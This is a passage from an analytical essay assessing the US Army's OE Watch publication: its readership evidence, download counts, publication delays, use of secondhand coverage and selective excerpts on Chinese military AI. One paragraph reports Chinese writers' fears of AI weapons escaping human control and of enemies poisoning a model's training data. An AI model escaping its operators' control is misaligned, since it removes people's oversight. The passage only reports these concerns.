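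Berg also sees a threat to the United States, and cites a general's estimate, given in testimony, that drones may cross its southern border more than a thousand times a month. The testimony is described as "recent", but the article cited for it dates from March 2024, more than a year before the issue appeared. It is unclear from the note how many of these drones belonged to cartels or carried weapons.

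## How the Army has used OE Watch and how reliable it is

The Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO) says in *About FMSO* that its products are "integral to critical thinking" among Army leaders, analysts and military educators, which implies that these readers use them. The evidence that officers read OE Watch is weaker than this claim suggests, and much of it comes from Army organisations close to FMSO.

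The intelligence staff of the Training and Doctrine Command, then FMSO's parent, promoted OE Watch. In a December 2020 newsletter, TRADOC G2 (2020) listed the next issue under "Coming Soon", next to Army manuals on North Korea and China. The newsletter also announced a conference for people who design and use the Army's training scenarios, so its readers probably included some who could work a foreign press report into an exercise. A later newsletter from TRADOC G2 (2022) linked directly to two back issues.

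OE Watch also links to the Worldwide Equipment Guide, the Army's online catalogue of foreign weapons, where readers can look up the specifications of a rifle or a ship. Hurst's item on robot wolves has two of these links, as does an item on Chinese aircraft carriers in issue 7. Because the links lead from OE Watch to the guide, they are no evidence that people who use the guide ever come across OE Watch.

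Citations are better evidence. *The Russian Way of War* (Grau and Bartles, 2017) cites a November 2015 OE Watch item on the Zauralets, a light artillery gun, in a passage about how Russia's airborne forces give up armour to save weight. But Grau and Bartles both work at FMSO, and Bartles wrote the item. The citation mainly shows how FMSO reuses its short items in longer works, though the book may reach officers who never open OE Watch. A citation by someone outside FMSO, in an Army manual or a student's thesis, would be stronger evidence.

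### From an Army blog to New Delhi

The Army's use of OE Watch is easiest to trace for the item on intelligentization from about December 2019. The Mad Scientist Laboratory, an Army blog that publishes essays on future war, reprinted it. This is a real Army use, but a modest one, because the blog and FMSO belonged to the same intelligence staff.

The translation then reached a wider public through The National Interest. In *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare*, the journalist Michael Peck quotes at length from what appear to be the same FMSO excerpts. The Chinese text predicts that "human fighters will fade away from the first line of fighting" and that implants and exoskeletons will turn soldiers into "superman combatants". Peck's headline declares humans obsolete, but the excerpts don't support that, because soldiers with implants would still be soldiers and people would still have a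 part in war behind the front line.

By 5 February 2020 Peck's article had reached India. *Chinese Cognitive Domain Warfare* (2020), a paper from the New Delhi defence think tank CENJOWS, repeats some of the article's paragraphs almost word for word and lists its web address at the end. These paragraphs include Peck's own remarks about Google and the Pentagon, so an Indian officer could easily mistake an American journalist's opinion for research on China.

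The public also uses FMSO's work on Russia. Wikipedia's *Russian Unmanned Systems Forces* cites an FMSO article on how Russian doctrine for unmanned vehicles evolved in Ukraine. So there is decent evidence that outsiders treat FMSO as a free source of translation and expertise, but this doesn't show that a brigade staff does the same.

### What the download counts show

The Foreign Military Studies Office (FMSO) shows download counts for each document on its file pages. One page, *OE Watch Articles 2*, lists single articles, including 20 that FMSO posted between 24 April and 5 May 2023. By November 2025, two of those posted on 5 May had 64 and 71 downloads. One was about West African military governments and sanctions, the other about Mali's reliance on Russia. Both figures are typical of the page, where the average was 62. The most downloaded article, by Bartles on the assault detachments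 of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, had 110.

The office's longer studies did far better. On the page Foreign Military Studies Office's *FMSO Monographs*, the three newest had these counts by November 2025:

| Monograph | Posted | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State's expansion into southern Nigeria | 20 February 2024 | 694 |
| Security cooperation between China and Tajikistan | 5 February 2024 | 960 |
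| The PLA's close air support | 20 December 2023 | 1,434 |

The 20 monographs on the page average almost 1,170 downloads, about 19 times the average for the articles. The top two are versions of one study, on Turkey as a "drone superpower", and have 4,857 downloads combined. A 2021 study of Russian robotics has 1,543. So the editors seem to be right that drones attract readers.

The counts almost certainly understate the readership of OE Watch. FMSO kept back issues in a separate folder, so downloading a whole issue would not add to the count for any article in it. Some articles also had their own pages on another Army website. Readers can view a file without downloading it, and an officer can email one copy to a whole staff. Other errors inflate the counts, because people download files they never open, and automated web indexers may download them too.

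The bigger problem is that the counts don't record who downloaded the articles. Seventy downloads would be a good result for a short article if they came from instructors preparing classes, but worthless if they came from web crawlers. A study of readers could distinguish between the two. *PLA Watch* (2025), the Center for China Analysis' monthly newsletter on Chinese military writings, has tried something similar. Six months after its launch, it reported nearly 1,800 subscribers and asked them to fill in a survey.

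### Weeks and months late

Bartles's item on Russia's Unmanned Vehicle Troops came out about 11 weeks after the *Izvestia* article it used. Issue 7 carried Hurst's anti-AI item 119 days after the *PLA Daily* article, and issue 8 carried the item on robot wolves 155 days after the Chinese television broadcast.

Research probably accounts for little of the longest delay. Hurst's notes in the Foreign Military Studies Office's issue 8 show that the analyst consulted a profile of the robot's manufacturer on 7 August, 23 days after the broadcast. The other 132 days went to editing, approval, any remaining writing and waiting for the rest of the issue, in unknown proportions.

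OE Watch has been quicker in the past. Its November 2015 item on the Zauralets gun apparently drew on a Russian report of 5 October, so the delay was at most eight weeks.

Readers may also see single articles before the compiled issue. Hurst's earlier item on unmanned systems in Chinese exercises has its own web page, dated 14 November 2024. If FMSO also released the 2025 items separately, the delays given above are overestimates. FMSO did not always post separate articles quickly, though. Most of the articles it posted around the start of May 2023 have 1 March in their file names.

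The delay mattered little for the Russian item because, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, Putin's order establishing the branch came only that autumn. It mattered more for the anti-AI item. Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025) is dated 21 May, one day after the *PLA Daily* article, and quotes Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University. An officer who followed the English-language news could have known about the subject almost four months before issue 7, so only the translated text in Hurst's item would have been new to them.

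### The "kill list"

In Issue 2 of 2025, OE Watch based an item about a PLA "kill list" for American aircraft carriers on second-hand, English-language coverage. The original article, by a PLA expert on electronic countermeasures, appeared in *Defence Industry Conversion in China*, a magazine that a state agency supervises. The *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, reported on it in December 2024. Others retold the *Post*'s version, as in *China's plan to cripple US Navy's CEC network revealed* (2024), from The Week in India.

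The story became more dramatic as news outlets retold it. According to The Week, the expert wrote that the information "can provide references for the development of electronic countermeasures technology". This sounds like an engineer explaining why it is useful to know which American radars, sensors and radio links to jam. The South China Morning Post included the article in a news round-up headlined *PLA electronic war 'kill list', how China can survive Trump threats*. The Week's headline called it a plan to cripple the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network through which American warships share radar data. Readers would need the Chinese article to judge how close the expert came to describing a plan.

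OE Watch's analyst warned readers that it is unclear whether the PLA could carry out such an attack, and that one of the sources is open to dispute. Hurst's anti-AI item, whose title goes beyond its sources, would have benefited from the same caution. But a warning doesn't make up for the missing original. OE Watch is most useful when it gives Americans a text they could not otherwise read, and they can already read the *South China Morning Post*, which is published in English.

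### Hand-picked excerpts and systematic studies

An excerpt can be accurate but unrepresentative. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), by a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, avoids this problem by reviewing all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. It finds that 132 of them, more than a third, discuss military AI. Forty deal with military decision-making, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with cognitive domain operations and ten with battlefield awareness.

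Some of the Chinese writers on decision-making expect AI to take over in phases. At first a commander would ask a language model about similar past battles. Later the model would draft plans for reconnaissance and firing, and finally AI would dominate decisions during the fighting. The 2025 issues of OE Watch counted earlier contain four Chinese items on AI or unmanned systems, and none is mainly about commanders' decisions. The comparison is rough because the Chinese writings and the OE Watch issues are from different years, but an officer who relied on those four items would have missed the use of AI that PLA theorists wrote about most.

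Takagi also found that Chinese writers worry a good deal about weapons that escape human control, biased training data, and wars that escalate faster than politicians can react. Some point out that an enemy could contaminate a model's data, or use camouflage to make true and false information hard to separate. The 2025 anti-AI article looks less novel given that *PLA Daily* had already printed such fears in 2023, though the later writer turned them into a method of attack. Other Chinese writers argue that people will remain decisive in war for the foreseeable future. The excerpts that Peck quoted give no hint of this view.

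Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the dangers but is betting that AI will create new forms of warfare in which today's problems no longer matter. One Chinese writer compares these problems to the horse manure on London's streets, which stopped being a problem when cars replaced carriages.

Takagi's method is also limited because it covers only one newspaper's theory articles for one year, and theorists write about what an army might do. The count is careful, but Takagi makes an error outside it, writing that nobody mentioned intelligentization at the 2017 Party Congress, although Xi called for it in his speech there.

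Procurement records show more directly what the PLA is trying to obtain. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) points to two studies of these records. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from February 2026, examines thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA invites bids to supply something it wants. The second study uses 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from the same two years. A request shows that somebody in the PLA wants a device and a contract shows that somebody is paying for it, but neither shows that the device works. Secret projects presumably leave no public notice. Even so, this is more evidence than Hurst had for the anti-AI item.

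Hand-picking can also miss a prominent article. In January 2025 *PLA Daily* published a full page on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect war. AGI means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. According to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the article got a brief notice in *PLA Watch* that March and almost no other attention in the West. A specialist blog published a partial translation with errors a year later. None of the six OE Watch issues counted earlier has an item on the article. It would have suited OE Watch because it was official, dealt with the future of war, and had no good English version.

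### Whether an alert needs to be more than an alert

It is largely fair to say, in FMSO's defense, that OE Watch alerts busy readers to things they might otherwise miss and that FMSO never presented it as deep analysis, although its early description of OE Watch did promise "analysis". A two-page item can't reasonably be expected to review 370 articles.

The reply doesn't excuse everything, however. An alert should be prompt, and five months is slow. Many readers will read only the title, so an exaggerated title does more harm in OE Watch than it would in a long study. FMSO also says that it emphasises "understudied or unconsidered" subjects, but Chinese military AI is already widely studied. OE Watch probably adds more with its items on less-studied subjects, such as Cameroon's efforts to stop its soldiers leaving to fight for Russia.

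Good items about the PLA are also getting harder to write. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, argues that authoritative Chinese texts are becoming scarcer, and that articles in *PLA Daily* are often full of jargon or vague about how the PLA would use new technology in wartime. In February 2025 China's internet regulator issued rules against publishing undisclosed information about weapons tests, exercises and unit capabilities. The rules apply to individual social media users as well as online services, so writers on Sohu or Tencent have good reason to stick to what state media have already shown. The Sohu and NetEase pieces on the robot wolves, which retell a television broadcast, fit this pattern.

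Morris wants the US government to revive its public translation service, once called the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, perhaps with help from the Library of Congress. Such a service could supply whole articles and textbooks, which OE Watch's half-page excerpts can't replace. The excerpts are still useful while no public service exists.

### The Air Force's counterpart

The US Air Force has had a more ambitious open-source centre, the China Aerospace Studies Institute at Air University. It has published English versions of whole PLA textbooks, including two editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, and has sent instructors to teach units about the PLA. *China is Watching Us. Is the U.S. Air Force Still Watching China?* (Mattis and Nye, 2026) reports that nearly 80,000 people visited the institute's website in 2025 and downloaded more than 50,000 reports. The institute, which had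 ten civilian staff, also mailed more than 1,200 printed reports and gave away over 10,000 packs of playing cards about the PLA.

For comparison, the 20 FMSO monographs had about 23,400 downloads in total by November 2025, and some had been online for more than four years. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the institute's figures cover its entire website. Still, they suggest that a small military office can find a large audience for open-source work, even with longer documents.

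Despite this audience, Air University decided to close the institute, according to a notice that appeared on the institute's website in September 2026 and later disappeared. The Air Force maintains that the institute's military members will continue its mission. Mattis and Nye reply that these amount to two master sergeants and a deputy's post that has been empty for more than a year, and the institute's director, Brendan Mulvaney, says that civilians have always done all the research. Mattis leads the Jamestown Foundation, which also publishes open-source research on China, and Nye is a fellow there, so both have a professional stake in the field. Neither they nor Mulvaney attributes the cut to poor work or a lack of readers. Air University's main job is to teach officers, and the institute has no students of its own.
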